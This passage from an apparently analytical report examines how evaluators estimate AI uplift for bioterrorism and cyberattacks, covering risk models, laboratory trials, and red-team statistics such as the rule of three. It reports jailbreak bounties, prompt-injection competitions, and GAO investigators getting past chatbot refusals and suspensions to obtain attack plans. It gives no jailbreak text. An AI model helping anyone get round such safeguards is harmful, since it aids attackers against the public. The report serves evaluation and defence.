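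Only the rise from 1% to 11% comes directly from the imagined laboratory trial. The other changes are Righetti's judgements. An AI system that good would probably help PhDs too, and more people might try if they expected to succeed. Operational success stays the same because Righetti assumes that the system's good planning roughly makes up for the lower natural ability of the people who now get through the laboratory stage.

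To combine the factors, Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each with a different set of plausible values. The number of people able to make and release a virus rises from 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) to 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million). The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%). Expected annual deaths rise from 2,000 (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (about 1,200 to 305,000).

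The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups less inclined to attempt an attack. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that they would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

If AI or another technology also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, expected deaths would reach 52,000 a year even if the number of capable people stayed the same, so counting those people would not be enough to detect the change.

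### Redoing the sum by hand

Readers can multiply the values in the table to check how much each assumption matters. The arithmetic in this subsection is not Righetti's, and it uses single values instead of the study's simulations.

At baseline, PhDs contribute 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3 per million, or 0.0060 successful releases a year. STEM graduates contribute 0.0020 and others 0.0007, for a total of 0.0087. If each release has a 20% chance of escalating into an epidemic, the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.17%. The next table shows the results of changing a few values at a time.

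| Values changed | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| Laboratory success for STEM graduates only | 0.57% |
| Laboratory success for all three groups | 0.81% |
| Laboratory success for all three groups, and the share who try | 1.38% |

The effect the trial would measure accounts for only about a third of the increase. The rest depends on how much AI helps people outside the trial and whether it leads more people to attempt an attack.

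An increase in the share of people who try raises the risk much more if laboratory success also rises. If the share doubled for both STEM graduates and others while laboratory success stayed at its old level, the risk would rise only from 0.17% to 0.23%. Once laboratory success has risen, the same doubling adds more than half a percentage point. If AI does raise the share, which these figures do not establish, an evaluator who holds it constant makes a small error while novices are incompetent and a much larger one once AI makes them capable.

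The risk also depends on the mix of attackers. If people who cannot succeed try as often as those who can, the baseline values imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide. PhDs make fewer than 2% of these attempts but account for about 70% of the risk. With AI help, their share of the risk falls to about 18%, and STEM graduates account for most of the total. A test would therefore miss most of the baseline risk if it were designed around the typical attacker, and most of the risk with AI help if it were designed around trained biologists.

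The summary tables appear to mislabel the operational row as the percentage of people who "would still be caught or stopped". The study's detailed table gives nearly the same values (65%, 26% and 26%) as success rates, and the text says PhDs should do better because they have more believable reasons for ordering materials. Read literally, the summary would mean the police stop PhDs about twice as often as novices.

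If the percentages really were failure rates, the mistake would not show in the baseline annual risk, which would still be 0.17% because fewer successful PhDs would offset more successful novices. With AI help, however, the risk would be 2.4% instead of 1.4%.

The hand calculations also differ from the simulated results, partly because some of the printed inputs vary from table to table. With the detailed table's lower values, the baseline is 0.15% instead of 0.17%. The headline results are also simulated medians, whereas many of the printed inputs seem to be closer to averages, and a few very high values pull the averages above the medians. The medians for the three groups also do not add up to the median for the total.

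The effect is clearest in the figure for deaths per epidemic, which has an interval of 100,000 to 10 million. Under the lopsided lognormal distribution the study typically uses, that range implies a median of 1 million but an average of about 2.7 million, close to the printed 2.5 million. Multiplying 2.5 million deaths by a 0.15% risk gives 3,750 deaths a year, nearly twice the study's 2,000.

Expected harm is an average, but the study's "expected deaths" are the median of many simulated estimates. The average is probably higher. If the estimates follow a lognormal distribution, the average would be roughly four times the median, with or without AI help. Anyone comparing the cost of a safeguard with the deaths it might prevent would want the average.

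### What the reviewers thought

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. They read a draft, estimated a range for each factor and saw the overall estimate their answers implied. They then gave their own overall estimate, which could differ from the implied one. After seeing a summary of everyone else's answers, they could revise their own.

| Estimate | Without the new AI help | With it |
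|---|---|---|
| Able to make and release a virus, Righetti | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Able to make and release a virus, median expert | 75,000 (20,000 to 238,000) | 350,000 (50,000 to 850,000) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, median expert | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, all reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
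| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Expected deaths a year, median expert | 5,000 (58 to 237,000) | 7,000 (500 to 550,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, all reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The reviewers broadly agreed with Righetti about the baseline but expected AI to make less difference. One considered raising the share of people who would try but decided this was too speculative, and two others made similar comments. In the hand calculation, keeping that share unchanged lowers the risk with AI help from 1.4% to 0.8%, much closer to the reviewers' figure.

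The web summary of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives 0.1% and 0.6% as the main result. These figures match the reviewers' medians, while the author's own estimates in the full study are 0.15% and 1.0%. People who quote "the GovAI estimate" may therefore mean either pair.

The similar medians are weaker support than they appear, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning before answering. Their answers also varied so much that some reviewers' ranges did not overlap. The survey by Williams and colleagues is a better check because its respondents had not seen Righetti's model. On the most comparable question, their median risk estimate rose from about 0.3% to about 2%, though they also counted epidemics caused by laboratory accidents. This check is still not fully independent, since Righetti used other answers from the same survey to set several of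 the model's factors.

The reviewers' typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths. It is therefore easier to estimate how many people could attack than how many would, and hardest to estimate how many people would die.

### Counting cyberattackers

Cyberattacks are common enough that analysts can start with existing attackers instead of narrowing down a large population. Murray and colleagues, a team led by the research organisation SaferAI, do this in nine models of cyberattacks, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs to those who carry out states' highest-priority operations, and the scenarios include ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure.

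For each scenario, the researchers first used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate the annual economic damage from attackers who make little or no use of AI. A specialist checked the values. As in the four-part calculation, attackers and attempts per attacker are separate factors. Doubling either has the same effect on total damage, but an analyst would look for different evidence of each, because more attackers would mean new people or groups, while more attempts could come entirely from known groups.

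The researchers then linked AI help to two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. A simulation then combined the estimates into a range for annual damage.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems at the time increased the estimated risk. The increase was larger for a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in both sets. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

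Nine cybersecurity specialists assessed one scenario in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. Their estimates varied far more for quantities than for probabilities. The spread also grew as the test tasks became harder, so the experts disagreed most about the most capable AI systems.

Estimates of quantities vary more than estimates of probabilities partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Two experts who put a probability at 20% and 80% differ by a factor of four. The number of attackers has no similar upper limit, and if an estimate of it is ten times too high, so is the estimate of total damage. But the 100% limit helps little when a probability is tiny. In the bioterrorism model, for example, the interval for the share of PhDs who would try an attack covers a factor of 100.

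For the other eight scenarios, language models provided the estimates instead of human experts. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the models' probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of the increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often much lower. The models' estimates also expressed less uncertainty. One human expert checked their figures for implausible values, but that would not necessarily correct a general tendency towards low estimates. The results for these eight scenarios may therefore understate both the growth in attackers and the uncertainty about it.

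GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports that few published models explain how AI's hacking abilities would lead to harm, and it adds one for self-spreading programs that destroy data. Analysts therefore currently have few independent estimates to compare with SaferAI's.

### Whether multiplying guesses helps

Many of the factors are guesses, so the value of multiplying them is open to question. In replies to a post about the SaferAI models, one critic argued that researchers would do better to describe an AI system to experts and ask them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. On this view, multiplying the factors gives an impression of rigour but can leave out the considerations that matter most. A model that treats its factors as independent misses the ways they affect each other. For example, if a type of attack becomes very profitable, the number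 of attempts may soar. Defenders who lose a lot of money will then spend more on protection, and attackers may run out of easy targets.

The critic also thought that narrow questions could hide disagreement. Experts who agree on every factor but not on the total must disagree about how the factors combine, and the model's builders have decided that for them.

Krys, a SaferAI researcher, replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. When people estimate a total directly, each may have a different scenario in mind, which makes their disagreement hard to interpret. Krys pointed to research from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question into parts produced better estimates, but acknowledged that the research was old and might not apply to this kind of model. Unlike a single total, a breakdown also shows where the risk comes from.

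Krys accepted much of the criticism as well. The models are limited because they treat the factors as independent and assume that attackers and defenders don't change. The researchers could add links between factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the models worse. It is also unclear whether asking narrower questions still helps once the answers are multiplied together.

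Reviewers in the bioterrorism study estimated both the individual factors and the overall total, which allows a limited comparison of the two methods. Several reviewers chose a total different from the one their factors implied, but the model was generally close to their overall estimates. However, they had already seen the implied total, so the study doesn't show what they would have said if asked directly. One reviewer thought the process would compound errors and wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

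Righetti had also warned the reviewers that splitting an event into many stages can make it seem less likely than it is, because people forget that anyone who gets past one obstacle is more likely to get past the next. One reviewer found laboratory and operational success too closely linked to estimate separately.

The critic is right about dependence between factors. In the hand calculation, more than 40% of the increase in risk comes from the combination of greater ability and greater willingness to try. Righetti captured this combined effect only by deciding to raise both factors. But a reader can see that decision, reject it and recalculate, which is impossible with a single overall guess.

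Separate estimates can also reveal apparent inconsistencies in the overall ones. With AI help, experts' median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled, but their median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. These estimates may not contradict each other, since the medians may come from different people. But researchers can ask about the mismatch, which they would not have seen from an estimate of deaths alone.

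These models are therefore best used to find out which assumptions most affect the answer, with direct estimates as a check on the total. Krys hopes to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find where the breakdown is unrealistic. SaferAI had not yet done so because it lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

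## Attackers' skill, time and money

In the estimates of bioterrorism, most of the expected successes come from the few people who keep trying for six months or more. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes a risk model based on such persistence. AI help lets an attacker achieve more in each month of work, while safeguards waste some of the attacker's time. If safeguards waste enough time, most attackers will give up before they succeed.

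### Time as the cost of an attack

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer whose AI assistant could help a novice working alone to cause large-scale harm. A time-cost curve gives the novice's chance of success for each amount of time spent. A willingness-to-pay distribution describes how much time, rather than money, novices will spend before giving up. Another curve relates the time someone spends evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests the assistant then fulfils. Experts estimate the willingness to pay and the chance of success without AI, and they use capability tests to help estimate the chance of success with it.

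To measure how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, the developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests and records how long its members take to get useful answers. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). Account bans would interrupt the test, so the developer lets banned members continue but adds to their recorded time. A second team works out how much to add by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

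The researchers want the red team to be better than real novices at evading safeguards, so that any error overstates the risk. They suggest hiring people who have done it before, paying bonuses for success, dropping members who do much worse than the rest, and excluding anyone who would profit from the model's release.

Money plays a much smaller part. The definition of a novice includes a $30,000 limit, but none of the equations do. A novice with $25,000 and one with $500 have the same time-cost curve, even though the second could not afford the laboratory equipment in Righetti's estimate, which costs at least $10,000. A novice can also save time by paying for a jailbreak instead of searching for one. The imagined developer responds by buying jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to something a novice might pay.

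### The equations

The uplift *U* is the difference between expected harm per year with the safeguarded assistant (*R₂*) and without any assistant (*R₀*):

*U = R₂ − R₀*

*R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt*

*R₂ = a × D × ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage per success, *t* is the time a novice invests, and *f(t)* is the willingness-to-pay distribution. The chance of success is *p₀(t)* without the assistant and *p₂(t)* with the safeguarded assistant. The integral averages the chance of success over all attempts, giving more weight to more common lengths of effort. This is the basic calculation of expected harm again, with the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker combined into *a*.

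The last equation derives *p₂* from *p₁*, the time-cost curve for the same assistant without safeguards:

*p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)*

Without safeguards, a novice makes *Q* requests a day, so *r* requests take *r/Q* days. *E(r)* is the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. For example, at five requests a day, 300 requests take 60 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 120 days as after 60 days without safeguards.

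The version above corrects the published equation for *R₀*, which has *p₁* where *p₀* belongs. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the list of symbols defines a curve for a world with no assistant and none of the published equations uses it. Safeguards only slow a novice down, so *p₂* can never be higher than *p₁*, and the equations as printed would give zero or negative uplift for every assistant with safeguards.

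### An example with three types of novice

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that novices make 40 attempts a year, that each success does $500 million of damage, and that evading the safeguards takes up half of everyone's time.

| Type of novice | Attempts a year | Time invested | Success with no assistant | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
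| Casual | 28 | 1 month | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Persistent | 10 | 4 months | 0.2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Obsessive | 2 | 12 months | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| **Expected damage a year** | | | $31.4 million | $214 million | $67.8 million |

Without the assistant, attackers would have an expected 28 × 0.0001 + 10 × 0.002 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.0628 successes a year, causing $31.4 million of damage. The assistant would add $182.6 million of damage without safeguards but adds $36.4 million with them, so the safeguards prevent about 80% of the added damage. With the misprinted equation, the same assistant would appear to prevent $146.2 million of damage a year.

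Obsessive novices make 5% of the attempts but account for 55% of the remaining uplift. How well safeguards work against them depends on the shape of the evasion curve as well as its average height. If everyone needed two months to find a universal jailbreak and could then evade the safeguards in no time, casual novices would give up before they got any help, but obsessive novices would still have ten months of unrestricted access.

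### What the model holds constant

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. The equations show whether each assumption, if false, would make the estimated uplift too high or too low.

| Assumption | Estimate too low if | Estimate too high if |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | AI makes quick attacks possible | Not applicable |
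| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | The assistant attracts new attackers, or attempts cluster while a jailbreak works | Bans and arrests put people off |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers learn from one another | Authorities tighten security after the first attempt |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attack takes | It also leads people to persist for longer or do more damage | It also helps defenders |
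| Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | They get the blocked information elsewhere | Refusals make them abandon the attack |
| Novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more | They collect months of answers in one session | They need fewer requests than assumed |

If ten novices rely on the same jailbreak, they may all succeed or all fail. Such dependence between attempts makes bad years worse, but it doesn't change the average damage unless one attempt affects how likely another is to succeed or how much damage it does.

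Assuming a fixed number of attempts is harder to defend. If the assistant in the example attracted 20 more attempts a year, an increase of half, with the same mix of novices, expected damage with safeguards would rise to $101.7 million. The uplift would nearly double, from $36.4 million to $70.3 million.

A cautious developer might allow for this by entering 60 attempts instead of 40. That would give an uplift of only $54.6 million, because the equations also apply the 60 attempts to the world without the assistant. To reach the right answer, the developer would have to enter about 77. A conservative entry therefore has to be higher than the number of attempts the developer fears, and the developer can't estimate either number from the red team's results. The researchers' separate simulation of a sudden safeguard failure also assumes that the rate of attempts stays the same after a new jailbreak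 is released.

An assistant can also change how long attackers persist. If early progress with the assistant led five of the 28 casual novices to continue for four months, the uplift would rise by a third, to $48.4 million. Evaluators cannot observe this effect with a red team that is paid to keep working.

### Trials of planning and problem-solving

Trials with volunteers provide some evidence for the time-cost curves. In 2025, Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. Participants with the model wrote plans that scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for a control group with only the internet. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times, below its threshold of 2.8. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

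The score measured the quality of a plan, so 2.53 times the score does not mean 2.53 times the chance of a successful attack. The ratio is also very sensitive to the control group's score. If the controls had scored 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have put the model over the threshold. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants, and three percentage points is a small difference in a group of that size. They also report that Anthropic's result contributed to its decision to give Claude Opus 4 stronger protections.

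Their own study covered eight sets of biology problems that people could solve on a computer. Ten people without a science background worked through written questions over two months, sometimes with AI models and sometimes without. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, typically did one long coding task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems.

AI help raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28%, while experts with only the internet scored 22%. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not using the models' full ability.

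AI gave no clear advantage on one long virology task, for which every participant received the key scientific paper. The researchers think this changed the task from finding information to reading it. If so, AI may help an attacker much less when they already have the right document.

A trial's control group affects what the trial can measure. When the AI developer Reflection tested whether its new model could help novices plan the reconstruction of a virus, it compared the model with Kimi K3, an existing AI model, rather than with the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial as small, not statistically significant and without laboratory work. A trial like this can help estimate how much danger one more model adds, but not how much AI has added since novices had only search engines.

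### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Laboratory trials test whether novices can carry out a plan, not only write one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial. The non-profit Active Site ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025, recruiting 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers.

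Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant across all the participants. After the trial, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks. It suggested that AI increased success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with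 AI also tended to get further before they failed.

These results make a very large effect unlikely, but they do not show that AI was useless. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The upper end of the confidence interval for completing all three tasks is 2.62 times the internet group's rate, or about 17%, so the interval just includes the ten-point rise in Righetti's imagined experiment.

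The sessions also add up to only 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the trial measured one early point on the time-cost curve, so it provides little evidence about people who keep trying for six months.

The models caused some of the failures. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which seemed to show that they lacked practical skill. But many had requested several DNA fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

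That figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But choosing fragments is a computational problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with current models.

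Updating it takes time. A co-author of the trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Companies launched four new leading models while the trial was running. The co-author proposes large trials about twice a year, with cheaper tests in between.

Even a large effect on novices would raise the overall risk by a smaller proportion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double.

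### How far volunteers resemble attackers

Active Site's volunteers had several advantages over a real attacker. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, chose from an inventory of materials and did not have to hide anything. The researchers also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. In these respects, the trial overstates what a novice working alone could achieve.

The volunteers were also unusually persistent. They received an hourly wage and a completion bonus, and 84% attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Righetti assumes that real attackers would give up much sooner. If so, the trial is evidence about the minority who would carry on, and an evaluator should not apply its success rate to everyone who starts.

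However, other differences could give attackers an advantage over the volunteers. The volunteers could not study the techniques outside their sessions, ask a friend for advice or post a question on a forum. They were also not selected for their determination to make a virus. Attackers could spend weeks learning to get better answers from a model, whereas the volunteers had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. But people who used the models more were not significantly better at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped.

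How participants are paid can also weaken their effort. Most of the people who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues were paid by the hour, with no reward for good results. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to try as hard as someone with a cause. Clymer and colleagues' bonuses for red teams would be one way to address this in future trials, though money is still a weak substitute for an attacker's motive.

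It is therefore unclear whether trials overestimate or underestimate real attackers. The METR article leaves the question open too, and adds that a trial measures both what a model can do and how well people use it. People could get better at using the model after the trial, even if the model stays the same, as they gain experience and other developers build tools around it.

A volunteer trial probably measures the difference between its two groups more reliably than the success rate itself, because many of the advantages and handicaps apply to both groups. A risk model needs both figures, because doubling novices' success rate matters far more if it rises from 5% to 10% than if it rises from 0.05% to 0.1%.

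### Whether hands-on skill is still a barrier

The main disagreement about novices is over tacit knowledge, the skills and judgement that people gain through experience and find hard to put into words. Examples include keeping cells free of contamination and recognising why an experiment has gone wrong. If making a weapon depends on such knowledge, a chatbot's written instructions will not be enough.

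Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also report that three AI models from 2024 gave them accurate guidance, in conversation, for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In their view, models can describe in words what success requires, and can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

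The bomb-maker shows that an amateur can do difficult technical work, but he is a single case, picked because he succeeded, and making explosives is different from working with viruses. The conversations show that the models could give correct instructions to two researchers, who could recognise a correct answer. A novice might not have known what to ask or might have missed a mistake. Joe Torres, who co-authored the Active Site trial, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that models often gave novices answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

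Others think practical skill still matters. The virologist Michael Imperiale, in the same article, says that releasing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Hindustan Times adds that nobody can learn from a textbook alone the essential skill of working out why one experiment failed and how to fix the next.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, accept part of this argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They divide tacit knowledge by how long it takes to learn. People can learn manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid, within days if supervised or weeks if working alone. Learning to run a whole procedure and spot common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years, and Jia and colleagues agree that this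 is a real barrier. But they believe the simplest routes to biological harm require only the basic skills.

The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI. Far fewer could assemble the DNA or produce the virus, and bad advice explains only part of that. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching a technique teaches something that reading about it does not.

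The UK AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus. The institute also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models were better than PhD-level experts at helping to troubleshoot experiments. However, the fivefold figure is for writing a procedure, not carrying it out, and the finding about laboratory tasks doesn't show how many novices would have succeeded without AI.

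The time-cost curve helps explain the two sides' disagreement. A skill that takes three weeks to learn stops people who give up after a month, but it barely delays someone willing to spend a year. A skill that takes five years stops almost every novice, unless AI can replace it. The evidence against a skill barrier is strongest for basic skills. Whether novices also need expert judgement depends on the weapon and on how well newer models can diagnose failures from a novice's photographs and descriptions.

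### Attack plans in less than 12 hours

Other kinds of attack need far less time and skill. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) covers two scenarios that its investigators chose with experts: a bomb intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario.

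All four chatbots produced plans with specific targets and methods, each in less than 12 hours. Every time, the requests set off safeguards, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that the information was enough to plan and carry out an attack. They did not carry out the attacks, and they worked with experts to decide which parts they could safely verify. The companies generally said they would keep improving their safety measures.

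So evading the safeguards took at most a few hours in these scenarios. Zhang and colleagues found something similar for biology questions: about 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Neither result shows how long a novice would need to get past the stricter protections that some developers now apply to biological weapons.

GAO's results also raise a problem for the two-week minimum in Clymer and colleagues' model. The minimum makes sense for a virus that takes months to produce, but the model would not count an attempt by someone who plans a substation shooting in one day and carries it out the following weekend. A developer who reused the model for such attacks would therefore leave out some of the most likely attackers.

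GAO had no control group that planned the same attacks with a search engine, so the speed of its planning doesn't by itself show uplift. GAO warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators were also professionals who didn't have to worry about arrest.

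## From a small red team to a large population of attackers

GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots, which shows that it can be done. A red team's failure is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer asks 200 people to find a universal jailbreak and none succeeds. After release, 10,000 people may try, and the developer needs to know the chance that at least one will succeed.

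### The rule of three

The simplest approach is to treat the testers as a random sample of future attackers. Each tester then has the same chance *p* of success, and no tester's result affects another's. The chance that all *n* testers fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* were large, it would take a lot of luck for everyone to fail. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that luck would have a probability of only 5%:

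*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3*

*p ≈ 3/n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) almost equals −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. With 200 testers, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5% per attacker, which is 150 people in a population of 10,000 attackers.

The chance of at least one success among *N* attackers is 1 minus the chance that they all fail:

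*1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

If each attacker has a 1-in-10,000 chance of succeeding, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 attackers will succeed. The next table compares this with what the developer would probably see beforehand.

| Chance per person | All 200 testers fail | At least one of 10,000 attackers succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | Almost certain |
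| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.98% | 1% |

The red team's result would almost certainly be the same in the last three rows, although the risk after release ranges from 1% to 63%. To be 95% confident that the chance of at least one attacker succeeding is below 5%, the developer would need about 58 testers for every attacker, or 584,000 in this case. No developer can recruit that many, so a red team's failure is reassuring only if there is another reason to think attackers will do worse than the testers.

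In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to AI and warns evaluators not to inflate *n*. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each adapted to the last answer, has run one trial, not 100. A second trial requires a different person or a fresh approach, with nothing carried over from the first. If 200 testers send 300,000 prompts between them, the bound is still 1.5% per attacker. Dividing 3 by 300,000 would give a bound of 1 in 100,000, which the test does not support.

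### Anthropic's private and public tests

Anthropic ran two of the best-documented tests of this kind and published the results in early 2025. Both tested constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic trains on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the private test, for which Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. About 183 of them took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

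By the rule of three, failure by 183 people leaves an upper bound of about 1.6% per person.

In the public challenge that followed in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

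The two results are compatible even if the people in both tests were equally good and the safeguards equally strong. One success among 339 participants is a rate of about 0.3%, well within the private test's bound. If each of the 183 private testers had had the same 0.3% chance of success, there would have been a 58% chance that all of them failed.

The tests also differed in ways that make a direct comparison unreliable. The public challenge covered a narrower subject with different questions, and an automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. In the private test, participants usually submitted a report, learned which answers had passed and got one more try. The figure of 339 may also be too low because it counts only people who passed the first question.

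Anthropic later tested newer versions of the classifiers with similar bounties. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks in a version of the older design, using about 695,000 queries. They found none in the final version of the new design, after about 198,000 queries and 1,736 hours. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would yield an average of only 1.1 universal jailbreaks, with about a one-in-three chance of finding none. That calculation treats queries as independent, which makes the test look more informative than it was. Finding no universal jailbreaks is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than it may appear, though the new design also did well on a stored collection of earlier jailbreak attempts.

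Public competitions have since tested AI agents, which can use tools and act on a user's behalf. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored in March and April 2025. In a later competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026), 464 people attacked 13 leading models with prompt injections, GPT-Red's main technique. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. Making an agent misbehave once is easier than finding a universal jailbreak, so these rates are weak evidence of how easily models could be misused for weapons. But even a low rate gives little protection against a persistent attacker, who at 0.5% would have an even chance of succeeding within about 140 independent attempts.

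### How testers differ from attackers

Red teams are not a random sample of future attackers. The resulting bias can make a test too harsh or too lenient, and often makes it both at once.

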